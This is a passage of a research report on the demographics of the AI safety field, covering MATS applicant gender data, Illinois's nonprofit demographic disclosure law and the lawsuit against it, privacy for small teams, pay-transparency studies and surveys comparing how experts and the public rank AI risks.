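Across the four cohorts combined, 77 of 989 women (7.8%) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) passed. The interval for this gap runs from 1.6 points in women's favour to 2.4 points in men's, so a large and consistent disadvantage for women is unlikely. These totals count some people more than once because unsuccessful applicants can reapply. Similar pass rates don't prove that MATS treats men and women equally. If the women who applied were better qualified on average, equal treatment would have given them a higher pass rate.

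Cohort 10 was also the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally and hid some information about applicants from reviewers. Women had a slightly lower pass rate than men in that cohort, but this is weak evidence that the new process made a difference, because women had done slightly better than men in cohorts 7 and 9 and slightly worse in cohort 8.

Missing answers are a more serious problem than chance. According to *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another study on the same website, MATS received 2,210 completed applications for cohort 10, so gender is on record for only 62% of them. Women's share could be anywhere from 19%, if all the others were men, to 57%, if all were women. Neither extreme is plausible, but a confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. The data on race are even more limited, with small groups and many gaps in cohort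 9.

The analysis also has no named author or publisher. Its website is dated 10 May 2026, and MATS does not appear to have announced it. Whoever wrote it had detailed access to application records and recommended changes to MATS's next selection round, which suggests it is an internal working document. The study of the applicant pool concludes that the share of applicants with bachelor's degrees has grown, but that share falls from 44% to 35% in its own table. The education figures for cohort 10 add up to only 75%. The gender counts have no such obvious errors, but they would be more trustworthy if MATS confirmed them.

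### From trainees to mentors

Another training programme, ARENA, reported that seven of the 26 people (27%) who completed its five-week course in London in mid-2026 were female, compared with ten of 29 (34%) in the previous round. The share would not have fallen if two of the men had been women. ARENA gave no gender figures for its 571 applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether fewer women applied or fewer got in.

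Combining counts from several programmes would give larger numbers, but it would count many people more than once. In a tally of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, 139, or about a fifth, had done more than one.

Trainees also have little say over priorities. Mentors have more, because they decide which projects to offer and whom to supervise. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about four men for every woman among its fellows and about twelve for every woman among its mentors. If the mentors were mostly people who entered the field years ago, the gap may narrow as more women gain experience, but it will persist if women leave sooner than men or get fewer senior posts. Finding out which is happening would require following the same people for several years, and the published MATS figures only compare one group of applicants with the next.

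### Where the people and money are

The evidence on geography is weaker than the evidence on gender. One estimate from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The underlying list gives each organisation's founding year, speciality and approximate headcount, but not its country. Five entries are recognisably Chinese, with about 45 staff in total, or 4% of the field. No entry is clearly based in Africa or Latin America.

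Some of this imbalance may come from the method. The compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated headcounts from their websites, so groups that don't describe their work as AI safety, or don't do so in English, were easy to miss. The count also left out university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. They may be the majority of safety researchers. Of 954 safety papers that another project found for 2026, only 150 were linked to a safety organisation or funder that it tracked.

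*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt to map every AI safety organisation for MATS in spring 2026, recording headcount and annual spending. MATS was expected to publish the full results later that year. Reliable headcounts would at least show what fraction of the field each survey had reached.

Research funding appears to be highly concentrated. The project that collected the 954 papers also searched papers' acknowledgements for funders and found Open Philanthropy in 120, while the next two philanthropic funders appeared in ten and eight. The nationality and training of a few dozen grant-makers at one American foundation may therefore influence priorities more than those of hundreds of researchers. Acknowledgements show who paid but not how much, and they leave out the large sums AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

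Few counts of AI safety researchers cover the Global South, although there are complaints about its exclusion. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that Philip Thigo, a Kenyan ambassador, called the new network "timely but also late" because safety discussions had structurally excluded these countries. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, a government programme, said at the same event that developers test most models on mainly English-language benchmarks, although India has 22 official languages. A count of safety researchers by working language would help show whether the field has enough people to test models in other languages.

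### What organisations disclose voluntarily

A few organisations have voluntarily described the make-up of their own staff. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank that studies AI among other threats to civilisation, did so after its deputy director and a research associate left within about a month. Baum (2023) wrote in *GCRI Statement on the Demographic Diversity of the GCRI Team, January 2023* that the remaining team consisted "exclusively of White males from very similar backgrounds". Baum, the institute's executive director, and his co-signatory Tony Barrett said they were not happy about this. They had no vacancies at the time, but promised to make a special effort to recruit from underrepresented groups when they did.

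The statement is unusually frank, but it describes the team in a single month. Two resignations made the team entirely white and male, and two appointments could have reversed that. For a team this small, a list of everyone who had worked there over ten years would be more informative.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results* shows that a small organisation can publish demographic figures regularly. The charity, which works outside AI safety, surveys its staff and board every year about race, gender, disability and whether they feel included. It also reports how many replied. In 2024, 15 of its 17 staff did but only four of its ten board members, so the survey describes the staff well but the board poorly. With groups this small, colleagues may be able to work out who gave which answer, which is one reason organisations hesitate to publish.

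The most important gap in the counts concerns the people with the most power over priorities. None gives current figures for the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for the UK's AI Security Institute, or for the grant-makers at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Company-wide diversity reports would not fill this gap, because a safety team of 50 people barely affects the figures for a workforce of many thousands. The counts also leave out most of the characteristics that reformers want panels to reflect. They rarely record disability or social class, and none records whether a person has been harmed by an AI system.

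## Publishing demographic data: proposals, law and privacy

A disclosure requirement could fill some of these gaps if it covered the people who choose research topics and the characteristics that reformers care about. The closest existing model is an Illinois law, Senate Bill 2930, which took effect in January 2025 and requires large charitable funders to publish the demographics of their leaders. The law doesn't concern AI, but the lawsuit against it has tested most of the arguments that a similar rule for safety bodies would face.

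### What a rule has to specify

The Illinois law applies to nonprofit corporations that report giving $1 million or more in grants to other charitable organisations. Those with a public website must post aggregate demographic figures on their directors and officers within 30 days of filing their annual charity report. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Posting Standards for Charitable Corporations re. Public Act 103-0635* sets out the categories, including nine options for race and ethnicity. People may choose several options or decline to answer.

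| Question | Illinois law | What a rule about priority setting would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which traits? | Race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, veteran status | Nationality and discipline too, and perhaps lived experience |
| Which people? | Directors and officers | Grant-makers, research leads and panel members too |
| Applicants and new hires? | No | Yes, to show where a group drops out |
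| Who supplies the data? | Each person, with a right to decline | The same, plus a published response rate |
| How often? | Yearly, with each post online for at least three years | Yearly for large organisations, less often for small teams |

The Illinois figures would describe only a foundation's board, which approves the budget, but programme staff often write the calls for proposals and pick the winners. A funder with a varied board could have five grant-makers who all studied computer science at the same university, and the figures would not show it. The racial categories also suit American debates better than international ones. A researcher who grew up in Lagos and one who grew up in Chicago might both tick "Black or African American", although a panel short of members from the Global South would want to tell them apart.

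Counts of current staff change slowly, which is the main reason to publish hiring figures as well. Suppose a company's safety team of 40 includes eight women, or 20%. In one year five people leave, one of them a woman, and two of the five replacements are women. Women then make up 40% of new hires but only 22.5% of the team. Applicant figures help explain hiring figures. If women are 40% of applicants but 10% of hires, the selection process needs examining. If they are 10% of both, the company probably needs to advertise more widely.

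The right to decline protects people but makes the results less certain, as missing answers did for MATS's gender figures. The Illinois provision does not specify whether a funder must report how many people declined.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

The simplest argument for disclosure is that researchers who now judge race from photographs, or survey whoever reads a particular forum, could instead use figures that each organisation collected in the same way every year. Donors and the public could also use these figures to hold organisations to account. A donor who learned that a funder had no African grant-makers could ask how it chose its projects on African labour markets. The funder would have to explain its choices, though it might have good reasons for them.

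Opponents say that this scrutiny will push organisations to hire by demographic category. The Justice Department's *Attorney General Pamela Bondi Intervenes in Lawsuit Against Illinois* (2025) described the law's intent as "to encourage nonprofits to discriminate". According to the court opinion in FindLaw's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Raoul*, the challengers argue that leaders would pass over qualified candidates of the wrong race because they would fear "public shaming", harassment and the loss of partners if their boards did not look diverse enough.

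Supporters hope that organisations will react to their own figures by searching more widely for candidates. Favouritism could change a board's composition in the same way, so figures on the board alone can't distinguish the two. Applicant figures would help, because a wider search should bring in more applicants from the missing groups, while favouritism would change which of the existing applicants succeeded.

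The compelled speech objection is to asking for the data and publishing it, whatever happens to hiring afterwards. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, which brought the lawsuit, argues that the law forces nonprofits to discuss and advertise "controversial" subjects against their will. It also argues that the right to decline is weaker than it looks, because women, disabled people and veterans will answer so that their organisation doesn't appear exclusionary, and others will answer because colleagues draw conclusions from silence. This pressure seems plausible on a board of nine people who know each other well. It would also make the data more complete, so the law's supporters can't easily claim both that people will feel free to decline and that the figures will be reliable.

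Another objection is that demographics have no bearing on the quality of an organisation's work. Bloomberg Law's *Judge ‘Not Blind’ to Trump DEI Stance Pushes DOJ on Merit Claim* (2025) reports that a government lawyer argued at a hearing in May 2025 that "merit should be the primary consideration", and that the judge was openly sceptical. The objection is correct about technical skill. A table of ethnicities doesn't show whether a team can detect a model that hides its abilities, and published test results would be far more useful for that purpose. But a team can be excellent at testing and still choose its tests from a narrow range of concerns. Demographic data are relevant to that problem only if people from different groups have different concerns, or if fair access to influential jobs matters for its own sake.

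### The lawsuit in Illinois

The American Alliance for Equal Rights sued Illinois officials on 21 January 2025 on behalf of two unnamed nonprofits, Member A and Member B. It claimed that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The group's founder, Edward Blum, is best known for his campaign against race-conscious university admissions. In HR Dive, he described the law's purpose as "to force nonprofits to classify individuals by race and sex". The Justice Department asked to join the case on 4 March, relying only on the equal protection argument.

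Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman's ruling of 20 August 2025 depended mainly on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury or is about to suffer one. She treated publishing the data and collecting them as separate injuries.

- **Publishing.** Coleman found this harm too speculative. Every director might decline to answer, and nothing in the law appeared to require a nonprofit without any answers to post anything.
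- **Collecting.** Coleman accepted that Members A and B would soon have to ask their leaders "intrusive questions", and that this was a real injury.

Coleman refused to block the law because the alliance had not based a free-speech claim on the collection of data, but she gave the alliance 14 days to amend its complaint. She dismissed the Justice Department's complaint because the department had not shown any injury of its own. Her reading of the law also exposes a loophole, because a funder whose leaders all declined could apparently comply without publishing any figures.

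Illinois posted its list of categories about three weeks before Coleman discussed the law, according to American Alliance for Equal Rights and Illinois officials' *Joint Stipulation to Stay Enforcement of SB 2930* (2025). She remarked that, as far as she knew, the state had not yet published the list, so nobody could comply. The two sides signed the stipulation on 27 August, and in it the officials promised not to enforce the law against Members A and B while the alliance appealed. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Implications of Ongoing Case Challenging New Officer Demographic Reporting Requirements* pointed out that no injunction protected any other nonprofit.

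On 18 November 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Chicago unanimously revived both challenges. They had "no doubt" that the federal government could intervene, according to Miller (2026) in *Appeals court revives Trump challenge to Illinois' nonprofit diversity disclosure law*. Their ruling was about standing, so the courts still have to decide whether the law is constitutional. The law remains in force in the meantime, but it is unclear how strictly Illinois will enforce it. The provision includes no penalty, and the Illinois Secretary of State, one of the officials the alliance sued, maintains that his office has no power to enforce it.

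### Could the law cover AI safety funders?

The Illinois law could apply to an AI safety funder, but it probably doesn't apply to most of them. Venable's *Illinois Law Requiring Certain Not-For-Profits to Disclose Demographic Data Challenged* (2025) explains that it covers only nonprofit corporations formed in Illinois. Having an office in Chicago or giving money to an Illinois university is not enough. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, which are based in California and New York, would have to publish demographic data only if they had incorporated in Illinois.

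The MacArthur Foundation is a more likely candidate. It is based in Chicago and makes large grants, and it counts as a safety funder under the broad definition of AI safety because it funds work on AI's effects on society. If it is an Illinois corporation, the law applies to its directors and officers whatever share of its grants goes to AI, because the $1 million threshold is based on all grants to charitable organisations.

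The law does not cover companies or government institutes. It also would not cover a fellowship programme that gave money only to individual researchers, even if the programme were incorporated in Illinois, because only grants to organisations count towards the threshold.

### Rules elsewhere

Britain requires employers with at least 250 staff to publish their gender pay gap every year, and the first reports appeared in 2017 and 2018. Employers report the mean and median gaps in hourly pay, the gaps in bonuses and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. Most of this comes from payroll records, so employers needn't ask staff intrusive questions. But few AI safety nonprofits have 250 staff, and the AI Security Institute is part of a much larger government department, whose figures would not show the institute's separately. In 2025 the government consulted on adding pay gaps by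 ethnicity and disability, and proposed that employers report on a group only if it had at least ten people.

The American stock exchange Nasdaq combined disclosure with something close to a quota. Its rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2021, required most listed companies to publish a table of their directors' gender, race and LGBTQ+ status. They also had to have a certain number of diverse directors or explain why they did not. On 11 December 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the rule by nine votes to eight, in a case that another of Blum's groups helped bring. The majority held that the SEC exceeded its powers under securities law. That reasoning doesn't settle the Illinois case, because a state legislature passed SB 2930 and the dispute there is about constitutional rights.

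European data protection law is stricter about collecting data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits employers from processing data on ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Disability normally counts as health data, but gender and nationality are not among the restricted categories. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. UK law keeps a similar prohibition but has a specific exception for monitoring equality of opportunity. Anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, but a figure is not anonymous if readers can reasonably work out whom it describes. A safety nonprofit in Berlin could therefore publish its staff's nationalities fairly easily, but would need much more care with disability.

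Voluntary disclosure has become less dependable. Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped publishing their annual workforce diversity reports in 2025, as the Trump administration attacked diversity programmes. West and colleagues relied on such reports for their 2019 figures, so a researcher repeating their comparison for 2025 would lack several of the numbers. A legal mandate prevents organisations from withdrawing figures that become embarrassing or politically damaging, although mandates can disappear too, as the Nasdaq rule did.

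### How small teams give people away

Aggregate figures give individuals little privacy when a team is small. Suppose a safety nonprofit with 11 staff reports that none of them is disabled. A year later it has 12 staff and reports that one is. If nobody has left and everyone answered both times, anyone who compares the team pages from the two years can identify the new hire as the disabled person.

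The inference could also be wrong. An existing employee might have become disabled during the year or decided to disclose a disability. Readers would still suspect that the new hire was disabled, and the new hire could correct them only by discussing their own health.

The usual remedy, small-cell suppression, is to withhold any count below a minimum such as five. The organisation must hide zeros as well. If it prints "0" in the first year and "fewer than 5" in the second, readers will know that the count has risen, which exposes the new hire again. It must also hide the number of staff who are not disabled, since readers could subtract that number, 11, from the total of 12 to get the missing figure.

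| Method | First year | Second year | What readers learn about the new hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 0 of 11 disabled | 1 of 12 disabled | Disabled |
| Hide counts of 1 to 4 | 0 | Fewer than 5 | Disabled |
| Hide counts of 0 to 4 | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 5 | Nothing |
| One figure every five years | No figure yet | No figure yet | Nothing |
| Figure for the whole sector | 36 of 480 disabled | 41 of 502 disabled | Nothing |

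Withholding counts below five protects privacy, but it leaves small organisations with almost nothing to publish. If 10% of people in the field are disabled, a team needs about 50 members to expect five disabled members, and many safety organisations are far smaller.

A small team can report on a larger group of people by pooling several years of data. A nonprofit with 12 posts might employ 25 people over five years and report that six of them were disabled. It should then start a new count, because if it published a running total every year, a rise from six to seven after a single appointment would identify the new employee as disabled. However, pooling delays disclosure, so a team that became less diverse in the first year might not have to report it until the fifth.

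Sector-wide reporting avoids this delay. A trusted outside body could survey the staff of 40 organisations and publish one set of figures for all of them. With dozens of people joining and leaving each year, nobody could trace a small change to one person. The outside body would have to store the answers securely and avoid double-counting people who work for two organisations. Donors would learn about the field but not about the organisation they fund, so this method is much better for measuring the field's demographics than for holding individual organisations accountable.

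These methods can be combined. A small organisation could publish its own figures on nationality and discipline, which its website usually reveals already, and contribute its data on disability and sexual orientation only to the sector total. It could also publish its response rate, so donors would at least know how fully it had taken part.

The Illinois law includes none of these protections. It sets no minimum group size, although it applies to boards that may have fewer than ten members and the data it covers include sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. Each report must stay online for at least three years, so readers can easily compare one year's figures with the next. The main safeguard is a director's right to decline to answer, which works badly if only one director declines.

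### Does mandatory disclosure change anything?

The best evidence comes from laws on pay, because many of them apply only to employers above a certain size. Economists can compare firms just above the threshold with slightly smaller ones, before and after the law takes effect. If the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law, any new difference between them is probably due to it.

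In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues used this method to study Britain's reporting rule. They found that the rule narrowed the gender pay gap by about 19%, which would reduce a 10% gap to roughly 8%. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, not because women's pay rose faster. They also found suggestive evidence that employers facing more public scrutiny narrowed their gaps more, as advocates of disclosure would expect.

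A 2006 Danish law made firms with at least 35 employees compile pay statistics by gender. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022) that the gender pay gap fell by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity also fell, but profits did not, because the firms also spent less on wages.

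Austria's law had no detectable effect on the gender wage gap. In *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023) could rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 percentage points. Firms had to share their reports only internally, and employees had to keep the contents confidential. This secrecy may help explain the result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Danish statistics were not published either.

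Evidence closer to research comes from Canada, where several provinces passed laws that let the public see the salaries of individual academics who earned more than a set amount. *Pay Transparency and the Gender Gap* (Baker, Halberstam and colleagues, 2023) compared universities and departments that the laws affected to different degrees, and found that the pay gap between men and women shrank by roughly 20% to 40%. Because the laws named individuals, they exerted far more pressure than an aggregate table would, but they also reduced privacy in a way that few people would accept for data on disability or sexual orientation.

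These results suggest that disclosure can have an effect, but they concern pay, which an employer can adjust at the next annual review. Changing who works on a safety team takes much longer, especially if the team rarely has vacancies. None of the four studies measured research priorities, so they cannot show whether publishing a safety body's demographics would change which AI risks it studies.

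## Surveys of whether groups rank AI risks differently

Surveys are the most direct test of whether people added to a panel would rank AI risks differently from its existing members. The groups researchers have compared often differ greatly in how optimistic they are about AI, but less in which harms worry them most.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by sampling home addresses at random. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Fifteen percent of experts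 and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited.

Someone who worries less about every risk may still rank the risks in the same order, so this difference in general attitude does not prove that the groups have different priorities. Pew's questions about particular harms come closer to a ranking. The table shows how many people in each group were extremely or very concerned.

| Concern | Experts | Public |
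|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Of these four harms, inaccurate information worried both groups most. But experts worried far less about job loss than about bias, while the public worried about the two almost equally, so a panel of AI experts might well pay less attention to jobs than the public would like. Part of this disagreement is factual, since 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Better evidence on employment might therefore narrow the gap without changing who sits on a panel.

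*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger survey of researchers. In summer 2024, the team emailed the survey from University College London to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They compared these with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when people picked AI's negative effects from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

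The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses amount to 4.3% of the people invited, and researchers interested in AI's social effects were probably more likely to answer.

The newest comparison, Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), is much smaller. It surveyed 76 AI academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among the public, 83% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners, but both groups worried about similar areas. They differed sharply over the practitioners' own work, with 31% of practitioners but 4% of the public thinking companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Loakman and Lin recruited mainly through email lists and websites, and 30% of their public respondents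 worked in technology, so these percentages may not hold for the wider population.

Experts and the public also agree on the need for regulation. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts and about six in ten American adults were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) shared this worry. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, although the voters rated society-wide risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

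There is less agreement about who should make the decisions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the UCL survey, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Priority setting is upstream, so a panel of such researchers might share the public's worries and still resist giving members of the public seats.

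### How many people put extinction first

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk, which the team presents as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. However, the figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% concerned alignment and control, and 2% concerned advanced AI. Together, these categories make up at most about 9% of the answers, so few researchers put losing control of AI first. But the most common worry, at 11%, was malicious use, which belongs to AI safety even in the narrow sense.

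AI researchers are not necessarily experts on these dangers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

The public's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and it is easier to call extinction a priority when respondents don't have to say what should rank lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. But when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and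 children were the strongest.

### How far groups overlap

Two groups can have very different averages even if most of their members hold similar views. For a question with several possible answers, let pᵢ be the share of one group that gave answer i, and qᵢ the share of the other group. The overlap between the groups is the sum of the smaller share for each answer:

overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

In Pew's question about daily life, 38% of both experts and the public were equally concerned and excited, so the overlap is 11% + 38% + 15% = 64%. From 100 experts and 100 members of the public, a researcher could therefore form 64 expert-public pairs who gave the same answer, despite the 36-point gap in the share who were mainly excited.

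Smaller gaps between groups leave even more overlap. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry, so at least 92% of each group named something else. A panel drawn at random from these researchers would need nine women, or 17 men, to have a better-than-even chance of including someone whose main worry was bias.

Individuals also have mixed feelings. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. A survey that makes people choose between excitement and concern can make a population look more divided than it is.

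### Values, politics and discrimination

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) shows how much people with the same characteristics can disagree. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest as a measure of opinion. It asked people to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, the researchers had 516 people from a representative American sample, 607 online crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners.

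In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely to choose safety and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. Jakesch and colleagues defined a safe system as one that works reliably and whose developers guard against physical, emotional and psychological harm. That definition could also cover ordinary technology such as a well-tested lift, so the result does not mean that the public preferred the AI safety field's agenda.

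The practitioners valued fairness more than the public did, which counts against the expectation that broader participation would move AI bodies towards fairness. Among the practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Politics may have more effect on which harms people emphasise than on how worried they are. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that it had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

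People who had experienced discrimination were more likely to put fairness above privacy, but no more likely to put it above performance or to rate it as more important in general. This weakens the assumption that lived experience predicts a person's priorities, though it may still give a panel useful knowledge.

Jakesch and colleagues also used each person's gender, race, age, education, politics, experience and survey group to try to predict how important they would rate a value. Their models explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, and some of that came from the type of AI system in the question, such as disease diagnosis or film recommendation. Most of the disagreement was between people for whom the models predicted similar ratings.

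### Rich and poor countries

Most multi-country surveys measure how people feel about AI in general, so they can't show directly whether people in the Global South would rank its risks differently. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries and a separate American sample, all surveyed in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. According to New Space Economy's *What does the world think about artificial intelligence* (2025), the share was 50% in the United States and 48% in Brazil, but 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Brazil's share was close to that of the United States, so these figures don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries.

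Differences within a country can be larger than differences between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-percentage-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and India. Age may also explain part of the gap between countries, because India's population is much younger than those of most rich countries.

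Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that, in Ipsos polling, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI in every surveyed country with a GDP per head below $36,000, while people in richer countries were more pessimistic. Ipsos uses online panels, which in poorer countries tend to overrepresent urban and educated people. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are less likely to be mainly concerned about AI, so the panels probably exaggerate optimism in poorer countries.

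Raw percentages can also mislead when many people have no reason to answer. *AI job fears vary across regions*, in The Express Tribune, describes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries, in which 36% of respondents worried that AI could replace their job. In Pakistan only 13% were worried, but 52% of respondents there had no paid work and 26% gave no answer. More than half of the 23% who answered were worried.

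The South African technology site Stuff describes a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, and many put more weight on opportunities than on the harms that dominate debate in rich countries. Reformers who expect panel members from the Global South to press hardest for work on present-day harms may therefore find that some care more about access. But the survey had no comparison group in rich countries, where young people might also be more hopeful than their elders. In Ipsos (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited about AI and also the most likely to be nervous about it.

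*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) comes closer to comparing priorities. It found that news outlets in six countries, including India and South Africa, gave different AI risks different amounts of coverage. But editors choose what to cover, and their readers might rank the risks differently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that the overwhelming majority of studies covered North America, Europe and other high-income countries.

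### Gender and discipline

Gender differences in attitudes to AI are larger among experts than among the public. The table shows the share of people in Pew's American surveys who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 53% | 15% |
| Women | 30% | 7% |

Replacing some male experts with female ones would probably bring a panel's attitude toward AI closer to the public's, but a large gap would remain, because female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public to be mainly excited. The gap between experts and the public appears among both men and women in the table, so the shortage of women among AI experts cannot explain most of it. Pew couldn't make the same comparison by race because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded.

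Data from within the AI safety field bear more directly on research priorities. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, compared the interests of 719 applicants who gave their gender, drawn from its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Men leaned most towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. Women leaned most towards AI governance, and also towards cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict.

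Academic discipline could explain much of this gender difference. MATS noted that about 80% of people in software engineering and physics were men, while about 60% in the humanities were women. Suppose that 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have technical degrees, and the rest have humanities degrees. If 60% of those with technical degrees and 10% of those with humanities degrees are interested in interpretability, regardless of gender, then 50% of the men but only 30% of the women will be interested in it.

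In this example, recruiting historians of either gender would change a panel's priorities, but recruiting more female engineers would not. Comparing men and women from the same discipline would show how closely the example matches reality, but the MATS comparison does not separate gender from discipline.

Berg and colleagues found related differences in their survey of alignment researchers. Women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, although more than 55% of all respondents wanted this. The sample included so few women that these differences could easily be due to chance.

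### From worry to research priority

People may worry most about one risk but prefer to spend extra research money on another. For example, someone may fear disinformation most but think a safety institute could add little to what election authorities and social media companies already do. Funders have to consider what an extra grant would achieve, which depends on how many people already work on a problem and whether research can solve it.

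In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how large the risk was and how their community should spend its resources. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Yet on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Of the 59, 43 wanted to spend more on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and many attendees thought the field had neglected this kind of risk.

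They also disagreed widely among themselves, with individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 tended to want more spending on misalignment than those who expected this later. A funder could therefore get a real debate about misalignment by inviting people with different forecasts, even if they all came from the same country and discipline. But everyone at the summit already took existential risk seriously, so a funder would be unlikely to find panel members there who wanted the money to go to a different kind of harm.

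## Publication studies linking researchers to the topics they choose

Researchers' publications are a better guide to their priorities than their survey answers, because a paper takes months of work. But databases of papers seldom include authors' race or gender, and the largest study of AI safety papers did not examine either. The evidence linking researchers' identities to their choice of topic therefore comes from medicine and other sciences.

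### What AI safety papers study

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology, and three cover AI ethics. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether research on harm to Black people had grown along with AI safety. They classified the papers in two stages:

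1. A model read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the next stage could remove a paper but not bring one back. This left 8,374 papers.
2. A newer version of the model reread those papers with longer instructions and dropped any that treated safety or ethics as a side issue. It then recorded each remaining paper's subject, its methods and any mention of race or of harm to people. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

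Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers), when they narrowly outnumbered ethics papers. Safety and ethics papers differed greatly in content.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 94% | 69% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
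| Use data from human participants | 1% | 10% |
| Study systems already in use | 1% | 5% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and six of those mentioned it only as an attribute in a dataset. None named Black communities. Few papers focused on catastrophic risks, with 28 mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Almost three-quarters of all the papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

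### How far to trust the classification

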